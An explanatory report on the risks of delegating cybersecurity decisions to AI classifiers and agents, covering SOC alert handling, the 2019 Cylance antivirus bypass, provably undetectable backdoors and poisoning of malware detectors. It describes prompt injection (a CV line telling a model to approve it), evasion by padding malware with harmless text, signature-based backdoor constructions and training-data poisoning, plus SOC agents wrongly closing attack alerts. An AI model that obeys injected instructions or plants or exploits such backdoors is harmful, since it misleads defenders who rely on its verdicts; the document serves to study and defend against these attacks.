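# Risks of delegating cybersecurity decisions to AI systems that can be deceived without detection

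## What is handed to AI in security work, and why a deception can go unseen

Cybersecurity is the protection of computers, networks and data from people who want to steal, spy or cause damage. Much of the work involves deciding whether an attachment is safe to open, whether a login at three in the morning comes from an employee or a thief, or whether to cut a machine off the network before anyone is sure that something is wrong with it. Organisations now leave many such decisions to artificial intelligence (AI). Some of the systems are classifiers, programs that learn from examples to label a file or an email as, for instance, "harmless" or "malicious". Others are agents, which are language models that can use tools and take actions as well as write text.

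In security work, attackers benefit from the mistakes that AI classifiers and agents make, and may be able to cause them. An undetected deception happens when an attacker causes a security system to reach a wrong conclusion and neither the system nor its operators detect it. This risk is hard to manage because a deceived detector looks the same from outside as one with nothing to report.

### The path of an alert

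Large organisations usually run a security operations centre (SOC), the team and tools that monitor their systems for attacks and respond to them. *The Augmented Analyst* (Hubbard, 2026), an overview for the training institute SANS, divides this work into collecting data, detecting threats in it, triaging the alerts, investigating the important ones and responding to real threats. AI is now used at every stage.

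The first stage is logging, in which computers, firewalls and login servers record what happens on them. The SOC gathers these records in a searchable store called a SIEM (security information and event management system). Later stages cannot find what the logs leave out. Hubbard counts silent logging failures among the most dangerous problems in the field. A firewall may stop logging, or someone may quietly change a setting, and the team learns of it only while reconstructing an attack. AI products now monitor the flow of records for such gaps.

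In detection, human-written rules and classifiers that learn patterns from data search the records and raise an alert when something matches. Microsoft's Defender, a security suite for companies, combines decision trees, neural networks, graph models and small language models. Agents have also begun to write rules. SC Media's *The agentic SOC* describes one from Google that reads threat reports, looks for attacks that existing rules would miss, drafts new rules and generates artificial attack events for testing.

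The next task is triage, which means deciding which alerts are real, which are urgent and which the SOC can close. This is hard because there are so many alerts. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues, 2026) puts the volume in large operations at tens of thousands a day, with a negligible fraction leading to a confirmed break-in. A first-tier analyst or agent either closes an alert or passes it up. A colleague who receives a harmless alert loses some time and corrects the error, but perhaps nobody will look again at a real alert that the first tier has closed.

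Investigation means collecting the surrounding evidence and working out what happened. Google's investigation agent searches the logs and writes a verdict with an explanation. SC Media reports that this can take a minute, compared with half an hour for a person.

The last stage is containment, an action that limits an attack, such as isolating a computer, blocking an address or disabling an account. SC Media treats containment by Google's agents as the next step, with people making the high-impact decisions. Microsoft's Defender already contains attacks without human help. At QNET, a direct-selling company, a user opened a malicious file and two of Defender's detection engines raised alerts within the same second. By Microsoft's account, Defender took 102 seconds to correlate the alerts and choose a response, and the computer was off the network 128 seconds after the first alert. QNET's SOC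 had taken no action, and by the time an analyst picked up the case, the computer could no longer reach the attacker. Vendors choose which incidents to publish, so the case is good evidence that such delegation exists but not of how often it goes well.

### How far the delegation has gone

In *2026 SANS SOC Survey Insights*, Crowley (2026) found that 79% of respondents use AI or machine learning in their SOC, but only 36% have made it part of a defined workflow. Without a defined workflow, analysts use the tools on their own initiative, often with no agreed way to check the output.

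Agents have spread quickly too. The security firm Strike48 polled 534 security and IT leaders in Britain, Canada and the United States in the second half of 2026, and 74% had deployed agents in their SOC, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Most SecOps Leaders Are Changing the L1 Role as Agent Use Grows*. Thirty per cent of teams allow agents high or full autonomy, 23% let them act within set boundaries, and 47% have humans carry out the actions or approve them beforehand. Strike48's May survey, *Mind the Trust Gap* (2026), put deployment at 36%, but it covered only 100 leaders, so some of the apparent doubling may come from the change of sample.

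Strike48 sells agents to SOCs, and many of the available figures come from other firms with the same interest. In Prophet Security's survey, organisations left 28% of alerts uninvestigated, according to IT-Online's *As AI adoption grows, more security alerts are ignored* (2026). In Dropzone AI's, the figure was 55%, according to ITPro's *Security leaders are embracing AI in the SOC*. Neither figure deserves much weight by itself. Even at the lower rate, though, a fair comparison has to recognise that the alternative to an AI that sometimes misses an attack is often an alert that nobody opens. Forty per cent of Prophet's respondents said that their organisations had switched off detection rules, or had considered it, because they lacked people to look at the results.

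### Ways to deceive a security system

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), written for NIST, the US standards agency, sets out the standard vocabulary for attacks on AI. The oldest worry for detectors is evasion, in which an attacker alters a malicious input so that a trained detector classifies it as harmless but it still works as intended. In 2022, for example, according to US prosecutors, a New Jersey man wore various wigs to get fake driving licences past a face-recognition service, as part of a $2.5 million benefit fraud. Attacks on computer networks can be just as unsophisticated. The report describes a study of 4,600 samples that a commercial detector of phishing pages (imitation websites that collect passwords) had marked as uncertain. The researchers found that attackers had altered 100 of them to mislead the detector, using techniques such as cropping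 and blurring rather than the mathematical optimisation common in the academic literature.

Language models introduced prompt injection, an attack in which a model treats text placed in the data it reads as an instruction. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written by David C for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruiter who asks a model to score job applications. One candidate hides a line in a CV telling the model to approve it, and the model does. Programmers solved SQL injection, an older problem that looks similar, by keeping commands and data strictly apart in the database, but a language model receives the recruiter's request and the candidate's CV as one run of text and predicts what comes next. David C doubts the flaw will ever be completely removed, and advises designers to limit what a model can do when an injection succeeds.

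Poisoning happens earlier, when an attacker corrupts the data the model learns from. A spam filter that learns from users' clicks will let more junk through if a spammer opens enough accounts and marks the junk as wanted. Even a small share of corrupted data can have a large effect. *Trusting artificial intelligence in cybersecurity is a double-edged sword* (Taddeo, McCutcheon and Floridi, 2019) cites an experiment on a system that recommended drug doses, in which 8% false data changed the dose by about 75% for half of the patients.

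A backdoor is hidden behaviour in a model that appears only when an input carries a secret trigger. Poisoning the training data is one way to plant it. In the best-known demonstration, which Taddeo and colleagues also describe, researchers added pictures of stop signs bearing a particular sticker to a model's training data and labelled them as speed-limit signs. The trained model misread stop signs with that sticker as speed-limit signs. It read ordinary stop signs correctly, so a tester who did not know about the sticker would have found nothing wrong.

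An attacker using false evidence stages or forges the events that the system reports on, without tampering with the model. The system then reasons soundly from those events to a wrong conclusion. In a SOC, for example, an attacker could make an innocent account look hijacked so that automatic containment shuts it down. CSO Online's *Microsoft previews automatic device isolation in Defender for Endpoint* (2026) reports a warning from SANS researchers that, under certain conditions, an attacker could get all of a company's accounts disabled this way. The system does raise an alert, but the attacker's role in triggering it goes unnoticed.

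### Why a miss leaves no trace

A detector can raise a false alarm (a false positive) by flagging harmless activity as an attack, or it can miss a real attack (a false negative). False alarms tend to be noticed. For example, an employee who cannot log in will call the help desk. An analyst then investigates and marks the alert as false, and the error enters the detector's statistics. A miss produces no alert, so the SOC opens no case and the error is not recorded.

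This affects what the published figures can mean. Microsoft states that Defender keeps a confidence level of 99% or higher for its containment actions, and explains that confidence here means precision. Write TP for attacks that the system correctly flags, FP for false alarms and FN for misses. Then:

precision = TP / (TP + FP)

miss rate = FN / (TP + FN)

The first formula does not include misses, so high precision is no evidence that Defender misses few attacks. Suppose that Defender isolates 100 computers in a month and that 99 of them were under attack. Its precision is 99%, whether attackers struck only those 99 machines or struck 9,900 and Defender missed 9,801. Microsoft has good reason to publish precision, because a customer deciding whether to allow automatic isolation wants to know how often it will cut off the wrong machine.

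Crowley reports that the number of incidents handled has been the most common SOC metric for ten years running. The count would fall if attacks became rarer, but also if the SOC's detectors became worse, so a drop alone doesn't show which happened. Crowley worries less that AI in the SOC will perform badly than that "no one will know when it does".

Counting missed attacks requires a separate record of what actually happened. Tsegai and colleagues used recordings of a company-style network in which the attack steps were already labelled. They replayed one four-day recording through a SIEM, sampled 1,247 alerts, 225 of them from the attack, and had five common designs of AI agent decide which alerts to close. The best design closed 40.4% of the attack alerts and the worst 70.2%. The researchers then built a design in which one agent proposes a verdict, a second challenges it and a third decides,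 with a higher standard of evidence for closing an alert than for escalating it. That design closed only 3.1% of the attack alerts, but it sent 18.4% of all alerts to people, compared with 8.5% to 14.0% for the others.

The 40% figure is not a reliable estimate of the miss rate of a SOC agent in late 2026, because the experiment's main model, GPT-4.1, dates from April 2025 and nearly all the attack alerts came from two kinds of website scanning. Nobody was trying to fool the agents, so these were ordinary errors. When their log searches came back empty, four of the five designs closed at least 88% of the attack alerts, treating the lack of results as evidence that there had been no attack. Across all five designs, closing an alert after an empty search was right 937 times and wrong 211 times. A manager without the hidden labels would have seen 1,148 closed alerts and no sign that any had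 been closed wrongly.

Some misses do surface later. Among the SOCs in Crowley's survey, 77% respond to reports from users and 63% to evidence from threat hunting, in which analysts search for intruders without waiting for an alert. Victims notice ransomware because it locks their files and demands payment. In Prophet Security's survey, 60% of respondents said that an alert nobody had investigated later became a serious incident. In all these cases, the attack eventually produced signs that someone noticed. An intruder who only wants to read email may never produce any, so the misses a SOC learns about are a skewed sample of all its misses.

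### Random error and chosen error

Suppose that a detector misses 1% of attacks. If the misses fall at random, a company that faces 200 attacks should expect about two to get through, and it can prepare for two. Now suppose instead that one attacker has a private copy of the detector and tries 200 variants of a single attack on it. The chance that the copy catches every one of them is 0.99 multiplied by itself 200 times, or about 13%. So the chance that at least one variant passes is

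1 − 0.99^200 ≈ 0.87

or about 87%. The attacker throws away the failures and sends the variant that passed. If the company runs the same detector, it will miss this attack with certainty. The 1% was a fact about attacks that nobody had selected.

A better detector helps, but an attacker can offset the improvement by trying proportionally more variants. With a miss rate of 0.1%, the chance that at least one of 200 variants passes drops to 18%. It returns to 86% with 2,000 variants, which a computer can easily produce.

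The calculation rests on several assumptions, and the most important is that failed tries have no consequences for the attacker. On a live system, each failure raises an alert. If the SOC followed up every alert and shut the attacker out, the attacker would have one try and a 1% chance. If Dropzone's figure is right and the SOC investigates only 45% of alerts, and if an investigation ends the attack, an attacker with unlimited tries would still have only a 0.01 / (0.01 + 0.99 × 0.45), or about 2.2%, chance of ever getting through. Nearly all of the 87% therefore comes from the attacker's ability to try in private, without raising alerts.

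Criminals have paid to test their malware in private. In May 2025 the US Department of Justice announced, in *Websites selling hacking tools to cybercriminals seized*, that American, Dutch and Finnish authorities had taken down services that helped customers hide malware from antivirus products. Investigators linked the services to known ransomware groups. One site, AVCheck, let users scan a file with many antivirus engines without alerting the companies that made them, according to TechRadar's *FBI, Secret Service operation takes down AVCheck site used to test malware*. Private testing is harder against a system that exists only inside one company. David C expects that prompt injection will also take attackers several attempts, and recommends that defenders log failed tool calls, which may reveal an attack in its early stages.

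The other doubtful assumption is independence, and without it the true figure could be lower or higher than 87%. If all 200 variants share the one feature that the detector recognises, they will fail together, and 200 tries are little better than one. But real attackers can use each answer to choose the next variant, and Vassilev and colleagues report that recent methods typically fool a classifier in fewer than 1,000 queries without any knowledge of its inner workings. Attackers may not even need a copy of the actual detector, because an input that fools one model often fools another trained for the same task. On the other hand, the vendor may update the live detector between the test and the attack, and a second detector can still catch a file that the first misses. The 87% is best taken as an illustration of how much selection can raise a low error rate, not as an estimate for any actual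 product.

### Trust and reliance

Taddeo and colleagues define trust as delegating a task with little or no control over how it is done, and reliance as delegating it while keeping some control, above all the power to stop it. In their view, trust is justified only when one can assess how likely the trusted party is to behave as expected, and that assessment rests largely on past behaviour. However, a good track record may prove little if an attacker can choose the error the system makes.

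Taddeo and colleagues argue that past behaviour cannot justify trusting AI in cybersecurity. It does not predict how a system will withstand a new attack. It also cannot rule out an earlier attack that lies dormant, since a model with a backdoor behaves normally until the trigger arrives. Testing cannot solve this, because an input can be altered in far too many ways to try them all, so nobody can assess the probability of failure. They conclude that trust in these systems is unwarranted, but that delegation "can and should still occur" if some control comes with it. They propose three safeguards covering how firms build, train and monitor such systems.

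A clean record cannot rule out a compromised human analyst either. Someone with twenty spotless years could have taken a bribe last week, and organisations do limit what any single employee can do. But the risk is greater with AI systems, because an attacker cannot rehearse 200 approaches on a private copy of a human analyst, and a trick that works on one analyst does not automatically work on every other analyst in the country.

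When Strike48 asked security leaders what they would require before giving agents autonomy, the most common answer, at 57%, was proven accuracy in their own environment over time. Taddeo and colleagues consider that kind of evidence insufficient. A buyer can learn something from it about random errors, but almost nothing about errors an attacker chooses. Other popular answers fit the idea of reliance much better because they are forms of control, such as technical limits that an agent cannot exceed (46%) and a dependable way to undo its actions (40%).

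Even so, this sort of control helps with actions the AI takes, but not with alerts it wrongly closes. Microsoft points out that a security team can undo every automatic action Defender takes, which is a real remedy for a wrongly isolated computer. When a system wrongly closes an alert, there is no action to undo, and nobody knows that the system should have acted. The power to stop a system is of little use to people who have no independent sign that something is wrong. Rechecking a random sample of closed alerts would soon reveal a high rate of ordinary error, but it would do much less against an attacker who needs only one alert closed. A SOC that rechecks 1% of its closed alerts has a 1% chance of looking at that one, and the analyst would still have to see through the deception.

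## Antivirus fooled by harmless text: the Cylance case of 2019

In July 2019, researchers at the security firm Skylight Cyber got known malware past CylancePROTECT, a leading antivirus product, by adding text from a video game to the malware's files. The malware still worked. CylancePROTECT had rated the same programs as highly malicious but now rated most of them as safe and raised no alert.

Older antivirus relies mainly on signatures, which are patterns that analysts extract from known malware. CylancePROTECT, from BlackBerry Cylance, used a neural network to judge each program from its file before the program ran. Such a network can flag malware that nobody has seen before. Skylight Cyber's *Cylance, I Kill You!* (2019) reports, for example, that CylancePROTECT still caught Mimikatz, a well-known tool for stealing Windows passwords, after the researchers changed one byte of it. By their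 account, this put the product ahead of more than half of its competitors.

### How Skylight found the weakness

The network scored each file from −1,000 (most malicious) to +1,000 (most harmless) using 7,000 of its features. BlackBerry Cylance shipped the model with the product, and the researchers worked out how to run the scoring component separately. They could then test as many files as they liked without raising an alert, like the attacker with 200 variants in the calculation above.

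Some features were hard to change without rewriting the program, but many others depended only on what text the file contained, and text is easy to add. The researchers had to find text that the network associated with harmless programs. They got a hint from a short list of exceptions that overrode the network's classification of certain families of programs. One entry named a popular online game. Skylight guessed that BlackBerry Cylance had added the game to correct a mistake and had later retrained the network to classify it properly. If so, the network might have learned to give the game's text too much weight.

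The guess about the company's history is unconfirmed, but the weakness was real. Adding text from the game raised the altered Mimikatz's score from −852 to +999. The researchers then cut the text down to the 60 kilobytes that the network recognised and tried it on other malware. All ten programs on a list of the most common malware of May 2019 got through. In a larger test, the first attempt succeeded with over 83% of 384 malicious files, according to Security Affairs' *BlackBerry Cylance addresses AI-based antivirus engine bypass*. Adding more of the same text raised the share to 88.54%, or 340 files.

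### The vendor's reply

Skylight published its findings on 18 July without first giving Cylance time to fix the product. Three days later, BlackBerry Cylance (2019) replied that the technique got past one anti-malware component in certain circumstances and was not the "universal bypass" Skylight had called it. The company said it had added checks for tampering with features, strengthened the model against features that carried too much weight, and removed the features that were easiest to manipulate.

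BlackBerry Cylance found that the bypass worked 50% of the time in its own tests, while Skylight had reported roughly 85%, according to the CERT Coordination Center's public warning, *Cylance Antivirus Products Susceptible to Concatenation Bypass* (2019). The difference matters little to an attacker who can try several malicious programs. Even at 50%, at least one of five would get past the antivirus about 97% of the time, if their chances are independent.

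The evidence on the repair is mixed. In September the company hired SE Labs, a testing firm, to attack the updated product with Skylight's technique and others. BlackBerry Cylance's *Bypass Remediation Independently Validated* (2019) reports that the product blocked every variation, but does not give the number of files. On 7 September, seven weeks after the disclosure, Skylight Cyber reported that the bypass still worked on the home edition, but that it could not check the business edition. The CERT Coordination Center expected the patch to stop the specific text Skylight had used, but thought the remaining features "almost certainly" left enough room for tampering.

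### Why harmless additions can hide malware

A detector of this kind computes a score f(x) for a file x and blocks the file if the score reaches a threshold t. (Cylance's scale ran the other way, but here a high score means a suspicious file.) In this notation, evasion means finding a changed file x′ for which

f(x′) < t, while x′ still does what x did.

Suppose a detector adds up points and blocks any file with 5 or more. A piece of malware has suspicious features worth 8 points. Each piece of text typical of harmless programs is worth −0.1 points, so an attacker who adds 40 of them lowers the total to 4, and the file passes with all its suspicious features still in it. Real networks do more than add, but Herzog, McFadden and Cavallaro (2026) show in *More Is Never Less* that the first layer of many neural malware detectors computes this kind of sum. Added features can therefore cancel out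 the malicious evidence before it reaches the later layers.

Attackers can alter malware more freely than images. An altered photograph of a stop sign must still look like a stop sign to a person, which limits the changes an attacker can make. Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System*, point out that malware has no such limit, because a file is malicious if it does malicious things, whatever its bytes look like. Program files also contain space that does not affect how the program runs, and a web page can hold any amount of text in comments that the browser never displays. Attackers mostly prefer adding material to removing it, since removal might break the malware.

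The example also explains how a bias toward one game left Cylance vulnerable to malware in general. The 40 pieces of text take 4 points off any file's score, whatever else the file contains. Skylight's researchers had long been able to get a particular program past a particular antivirus product, but each program took time and expertise. With Cylance, the same text worked on malware as different as Dridex, which steals banking details, and Gh0stRAT, which gives an attacker remote control of a computer.

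Herzog and colleagues recount that researchers used the basic idea behind the Cylance bypass more than twenty years ago, when they got spam past filters by adding "good words" typical of legitimate email. Others later used the same approach against the phishing detector in Google's Chrome browser. In these cases the bias arose from ordinary training, but an attacker with access to the training data can also plant one deliberately.

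### How well the defences work

The most direct defence is adversarial training, in which developers create evasive files, label them as malicious and train the detector on them. Ponte, Gibert and colleagues (2026) left it out of *EXE-Bench*, their comparison of 30 Windows malware detectors, because it takes so long. The fastest method they found in the literature had needed 5.7 days for three passes through fewer than 300,000 files, and the slowest had taken months. The best detector in their study trains in four minutes once the features are ready.

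Researchers trained and tested 30 detectors on the same 749,986 files, then attacked them using 5,000 programs with increasing amounts of altered or added content. They scored robustness from 0 to 1, where 1 means the detector kept catching the malware at every attack strength. Accuracy on unaltered files predicted robustness poorly. A network that treats files as images had an accuracy score of 0.97 but a robustness score of 0.01. The most robust detector, which uses decision trees and features chosen by experts, scored 0.80.

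The runner-up, a neural network called BBDNN, scored 0.79, possibly because it reads only about 100 kilobytes of each file and some of the added material fell outside that window. The researchers also tested six versions of BBDNN with certified defences, which mathematically guarantee that sufficiently small changes cannot alter the verdict. These defences examine many fragments or altered copies of a file and take a majority vote. All six did worse than the plain network, scoring between 0.45 and 0.62. Ponte and colleagues suspect that the attack filled many of the fragments with harmless content, which swung the vote. The guarantee may well hold for small changes, but an attacker can add megabytes to a file.

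Herzog and colleagues tested a method related to adversarial training that needs fewer resources, using 224,965 Android apps from 2021 to 2024. They trained each detector on the apps from 2021. Each month after that, a simulated analyst labelled the 400 apps the detector was least certain about, and the detector learned from them. The attacker could add up to 100 code fragments from harmless apps to each piece of malware. The researchers calculated how these additions would change the detector's input, without building every altered app.

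They also tested monotone detectors, in which adding a feature can never lower the score. For any addition a,

f(x + a) ≥ f(x).

If the detector blocks x, it must also block x with anything added, so this kind of evasion always fails. The price is that harmless features can no longer count in a program's favour. The researchers measured the price with the F1 score, which, unlike the precision figure that Microsoft publishes, includes misses:

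F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

Three simpler monotone detectors lost 23%, 37% and 65% of the F1 score of their unconstrained counterparts. The researchers' own design, MalSets, lost 20%. The table compares MalSets with its unconstrained counterpart, DeepSets, and with two detectors from earlier work. F1 scores are in per cent, and the last two columns show results with monthly retraining on the attacked apps.

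| Detector | F1 without attack | Detected malware that the strongest attack then hid, without retraining on attacked apps | F1 if the attacker stops once the app passes | F1 if the attacker also avoids the analyst's sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DREBIN (2014) | 30.5 | 100% | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| DRMD (2026) | 43.6 | 100% | 32.3 | 34.1 |
| DeepSets | 48.1 | 96.5% | 36.7 | 30.3 |
| MalSets | 38.4 | 0% | 38.4 | 38.4 |

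Retraining helped DRMD and DeepSets a great deal but did not help DREBIN. Retraining also depends on the analyst seeing the altered apps and labelling them correctly. In the last column, the attacker keeps adding harmless code until the detector's confidence is too high for the app to enter the analyst's sample. DeepSets did worse against this attacker, though DRMD did slightly better.

MalSets is the best choice in the table if attackers alter all their malware, and DeepSets is clearly better if they alter none. A buyer would need to know how often attackers alter their malware, which is hard to measure because successful attempts raise no alert. The guarantee covers only additions, so an attacker who removes or disguises the malicious features can still evade detection. The researchers excluded such attacks.

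Gmail uses a model called Magika to identify the type of an attached file and send it to a suitable malware scanner. Nasr and colleagues found that changing 13 bytes misled Magika in 90% of cases, which could send a malicious document to the wrong scanner. They worked with Google's engineers to build a stronger version, which Gmail adopted. A well-resourced attacker had to change 50 bytes to fool this version 20% of the time. The improvement is large, but it depends on Google keeping some details secret, whereas the original model was public. The researchers also acknowledge that an attacker could change more than 50 bytes.

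### Do real attackers bother?

Nearly all of these attacks come from researchers. In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2023) argue that criminals mostly use simpler methods. A gradient measures how a model's score responds to small changes in each part of the input, so an attacker can use it to find the changes that would help most. Apruzzese and colleagues searched a public database of AI incidents and found no case in which an attacker had used gradients. In their study of cropped and blurred phishing pages, described earlier, most of the pages that confused the detector were simply unlike its training data.

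Their explanation is that criminals want to steal money or data at the lowest cost, and computing gradients takes expertise and usually a copy of the model. Researchers tend to measure the effort an attack takes by the number of queries to the detector, but the attacker's time may matter more. In a 2021 contest to evade a phishing detector, the winning team needed 320 queries and the third-placed team 608, yet the third-placed team submitted its solution first and the winners submitted last. Both teams relied on their knowledge of phishing.

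Apruzzese and colleagues also object that researchers usually attack a model in isolation. Facebook's spam detection has four layers that mix machine learning with other techniques. The first layers block attacks that depend on volume, including repeated queries, so few events reach the deep learning in the last layer. The response is also delayed, so a spammer may not learn which attempt failed or why. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) makes a similar argument about network intrusion detection, where outsiders cannot inspect the models or easily query them. On this view, a company with a limited budget should first deal with attacks that are common and easy to carry out.

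The sceptics can also point out that signature-based antivirus was hardly secure. Changing a single byte was enough to hide Mimikatz from many products, and Skylight Cyber concedes that finding a bias in a model is harder than getting past a simple signature. If Cylance's customers had gone back to signatures in July 2019, they might well have missed more malware.

The Cylance case supports much of the argument made by Apruzzese and colleagues. Skylight's researchers computed no gradients; they studied the product, noticed a game on a list and copied its text. That is little comfort to defenders, because simpler attacks can also work. In the Android study, an attacker who knew nothing about the detector and added harmless code at random still hid, on average, 62.3% of the malware that the ordinary detectors had caught. This result also fits the argument, which is a good reason to worry less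 about sophisticated attacks, but not a reason to trust the detectors.

The Gmail study complicates the economic argument. Misleading Magika with gradients was easier than fooling the specialised scanner behind it, because anyone could download Magika. Nasr and colleagues present this as a real setting in which an attacker should prefer the sophisticated method. However, they did not target real users, so their study shows that the method was practical but not that criminals used it.

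The lack of recorded incidents doesn't show whether such attacks are rare or common, because a successful evasion may never enter a database. Apruzzese and colleagues accept this, and write of their own answer that "we cannot prove it (yet)".

### What is new when the detector is learned

Any change to a file defeats a signature that is a fingerprint of the whole file. When a signature is a pattern of malicious bytes, the attacker has to alter those bytes. Adding a video game's text does not help, because harmless content does not offset a match. A list of such patterns is therefore monotone, in the sense used above. Developers of learned detectors gave up this property to get better judgements about unfamiliar programs, which made it possible for one addition to hide hundreds of unrelated files.

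When malware slips past a signature, an analyst can write a new one and know exactly what it will match. BlackBerry Cylance had no equivalent rule to correct, because nobody had written one saying that text from a certain game outweighs the signs of a password stealer. That preference came from the weights the network used to turn 7,000 features into a score. The company could remove the features it knew to be vulnerable and retrain the network, but a test such as SE Labs' could only show that the variations it tried no longer worked. Newer malware also targets language models that may review its code, by including text addressed to them.

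Both Skylight and the CERT Coordination Center recommend combining machine learning with signatures and other methods, so that an attacker has to defeat several different defences with the same file. Many products already do this. *Windows Malware Detector as a Compound AI System* (Ponte, Demetrio and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical sequence. Checking signatures takes hundredths of a second, analysing the file with a model takes a fraction of a second, and running the program in isolation to observe its behaviour often takes several seconds. To save time, the system runs the behavioural test only on files to which the model gives a doubtful score. The researchers built such a system and found that this filtering made it faster but easier to evade, because a file with a sufficiently harmless score never reaches the behavioural test. Skylight's altered Mimikatz, which scored +999, is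 the kind of file that would skip that test.

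## Detectors with a hidden backdoor

The bias in Cylance's network was accidental, and Skylight's researchers found it by studying the product. Someone who plants a backdoor in a detector can try to hide it from everyone else.

Researchers used to call a backdoor undetectable when it got past existing detection methods, and new ways of hiding backdoors led to new detection methods. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) defines the term precisely and proves that such backdoors can exist. In its example, a bank pays an outside company to train a loan-approval model. The bank can check the model's accuracy on applications it has kept back. But the company could build the model so that a tiny change to any application, perhaps in the last digits of the amount, makes the model approve it. The company could then sell that change to applicants.

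### A trigger that only its maker can produce

Write h for an honestly trained model and h̃ for the backdoored one, and suppose that both answer +1 for "malicious" and −1 for "harmless". An attacker who holds a secret key can turn any input x into a slightly different input x′ such that

h̃(x′) = −h̃(x).

The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient test can distinguish h̃ from h. A test is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size.

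The first construction uses digital signatures, which software companies attach to updates to prove where the updates came from. The signer uses a secret key to compute a signature for a message, and anyone with the matching public key can check it. Without the secret key, producing a valid signature for a new message is infeasible, even for someone who has seen many earlier signatures.

The attacker takes a finished model and adds a signature checker that runs beside it. The checker treats most of each input as a message m and the small remaining part z as a possible signature. The original model's answer stands unless z is a valid signature of m, in which case the checker overrides it. To use the backdoor, the attacker replaces z with a valid signature of m.

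Exposing the backdoor by finding an input on which h̃ and h disagree is at least as hard as forging a signature. They disagree only where z is a valid signature of m, so a tester who found such an input would have produced a valid signature without the secret key. Catching the attacker once doesn't help someone else use the backdoor, because even a hundred valid signatures don't reveal how to make another.

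The proof assumes that one-way functions exist. These functions are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse, and cryptographers can build digital signatures from any of them.

### When the tester can look inside

The signature theorem covers a tester who can only send inputs to the model and read its answers. An engineer who inspects the model's internals might well notice the checker, because Goldwasser and colleagues did not try to hide it. The engineer still could not produce a trigger, but could remove the checker or reject the model.

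A second construction withstands full inspection of the model and its training data. It works for a simple type of model called a random Fourier feature network, which computes

h(x) = sign( Σ wᵢ cos(2π(gᵢ·x + bᵢ)) ).

Each gᵢ is a list of random numbers drawn before training, and training sets only the weights wᵢ. The attacker draws the gᵢ from a distribution that looks like the normal one but has a hidden direction. Adding the secret key to an input shifts every gᵢ·x by a whole number plus about one half, which has the same effect on the cosine as half a turn. Since cos(θ + π) = −cos θ, every term in the sum changes sign, which reverses the verdict. The attacker can run the agreed training method faithfully on the client's own data and tamper only with the random number generator.

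An inspector could tell these numbers from honestly generated ones only by solving a problem as hard as finding short vectors in arbitrary lattices. A lattice is a regular grid of points, here in many dimensions. Cryptographers assume that no efficient method solves such problems for every lattice.

This backdoor is harder to find by inspection but has other weaknesses. The attacker adds the same key to every input, so anyone who sees one input before and after the change can recover the key by subtraction and reuse it. The network also has only one hidden layer, while modern detectors usually have many. The researchers describe the result as a proof of concept and leave open whether such a backdoor would survive further training. They also give a similar construction for another simple network, based on the difficulty of finding a hidden pattern in random data (the planted clique problem)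 rather than on lattices.

Nobody has proved that an attacker could hide a backdoor in a large modern detector from a buyer who inspects it. But if the lattice assumption holds, no efficient test can rule out backdoors in every kind of model.

### The lattice attack of November 2026

A fast way to solve lattice problems would weaken much of the cryptography meant to resist quantum computers, but it would also help anyone looking for this second kind of backdoor. Anthropic published a new quantum attack on lattice problems in November 2026, so it is worth checking whether the proof still holds.

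The backdoor proof appears to hold despite the new attack. Cryptographers use both generic lattices and structured ones, whose algebraic regularities make computations more efficient (Ryan, *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, 2026). The attack exploits that structure, whereas the proof relies on arbitrary lattices. According to CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), a statement by a group of cryptographers, Anthropic found no better quantum attack on unstructured lattices, and some of its other results strengthen the case for relying on them.

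Even against structured lattices, the attack is far from practical. CIRG estimates that the attack would need far more than 2^1000 quantum operations to break the smallest versions of the current US standards. NIST (2026) has reviewed the results and remains confident in those standards. Vinod Vaikuntanathan, who co-wrote the backdoor theorem, called the attack "very, very theoretical" in NPR's *Anthropic has found a theoretical way to crack advanced encryption* (2026).

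The signature backdoor works with essentially any signature scheme, so it does not need lattices. Biometric Update's *NIST plans faster phaseout of quantum-vulnerable cryptography* reports that US agencies acknowledged on 2 December that recent discoveries by AI companies affect cryptography now in use. If one of those discoveries broke a particular signature scheme, an attacker could build the next backdoor with another. Only a general method for reversing one-way functions would defeat the construction.

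### Poisoning a malware detector

The theorem is about an attacker who trains the model. Security companies tend to train their own models, but often on files supplied by other people. Severi, Meyer and colleagues (2020) point out in *Explanation-Guided Backdoor Poisoning Attacks Against Malware Classifiers* that many vendors get samples from platforms where anyone can upload a program. The platforms label each file by running several antivirus engines on it, so an attacker cannot simply upload malware marked as harmless.

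The attacker can get around this by uploading harmless programs that share an unusual combination of characteristics. The engines label them correctly. A detector trained on these programs learns to treat the combination as a sign of harmless software, and the attacker later gives the same combination to malware.

The researchers tested this on EMBER, a public dataset with 600,000 training files, half of them harmless, each described by 2,351 features. Their trigger fixed the values of eight features. When they poisoned 1% of the training data, or 6,000 files, a detector based on decision trees caught on average less than 3% of the malware that carried the trigger, all of which a clean detector had caught. With 0.25%, or 1,500 files, the poisoned detector caught less than half of it. Its accuracy on ordinary files changed by less than 0.1% on average, so a buyer's acceptance test would have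 shown nothing unusual.

Those figures assume an attacker who can set any feature to any value found in harmless files, but the tool the researchers built to alter working Windows programs could control only 17 features. An attacker with this limit and no access to the model did much less damage, and the two types of detector tested still caught 54.5% and 56.8% of the triggered malware. If the attacker also had only a fifth of the training data, 1% poisoning lowered detection by about 11 percentage points, and 4% poisoning by about 40. Only 61% to 66% of the successfully altered malware samples kept their malicious function.

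Severi and colleagues also tried to filter out the poisoned files before training. Their best filter removes files that stand out from the rest. The table shows how well it worked against two kinds of trigger, one conspicuous and one chosen to blend in with real harmless programs. In each case the attacker had poisoned 6,000 files and could change only the 17 features.

| Detector and trigger | Triggered malware caught before filtering | Poisoned files removed | Harmless files removed | Triggered malware caught after filtering |
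|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision trees, conspicuous | 55.8% | 6,000 | 11,480 | 99.2% |
| Decision trees, blended | 83.2% | 204 | 8,927 | 83.7% |
| Neural network, conspicuous | 41.0% | 6,000 | 14,512 | 99.99% |
| Neural network, blended | 84.6% | 175 | 13,289 | 80.3% |
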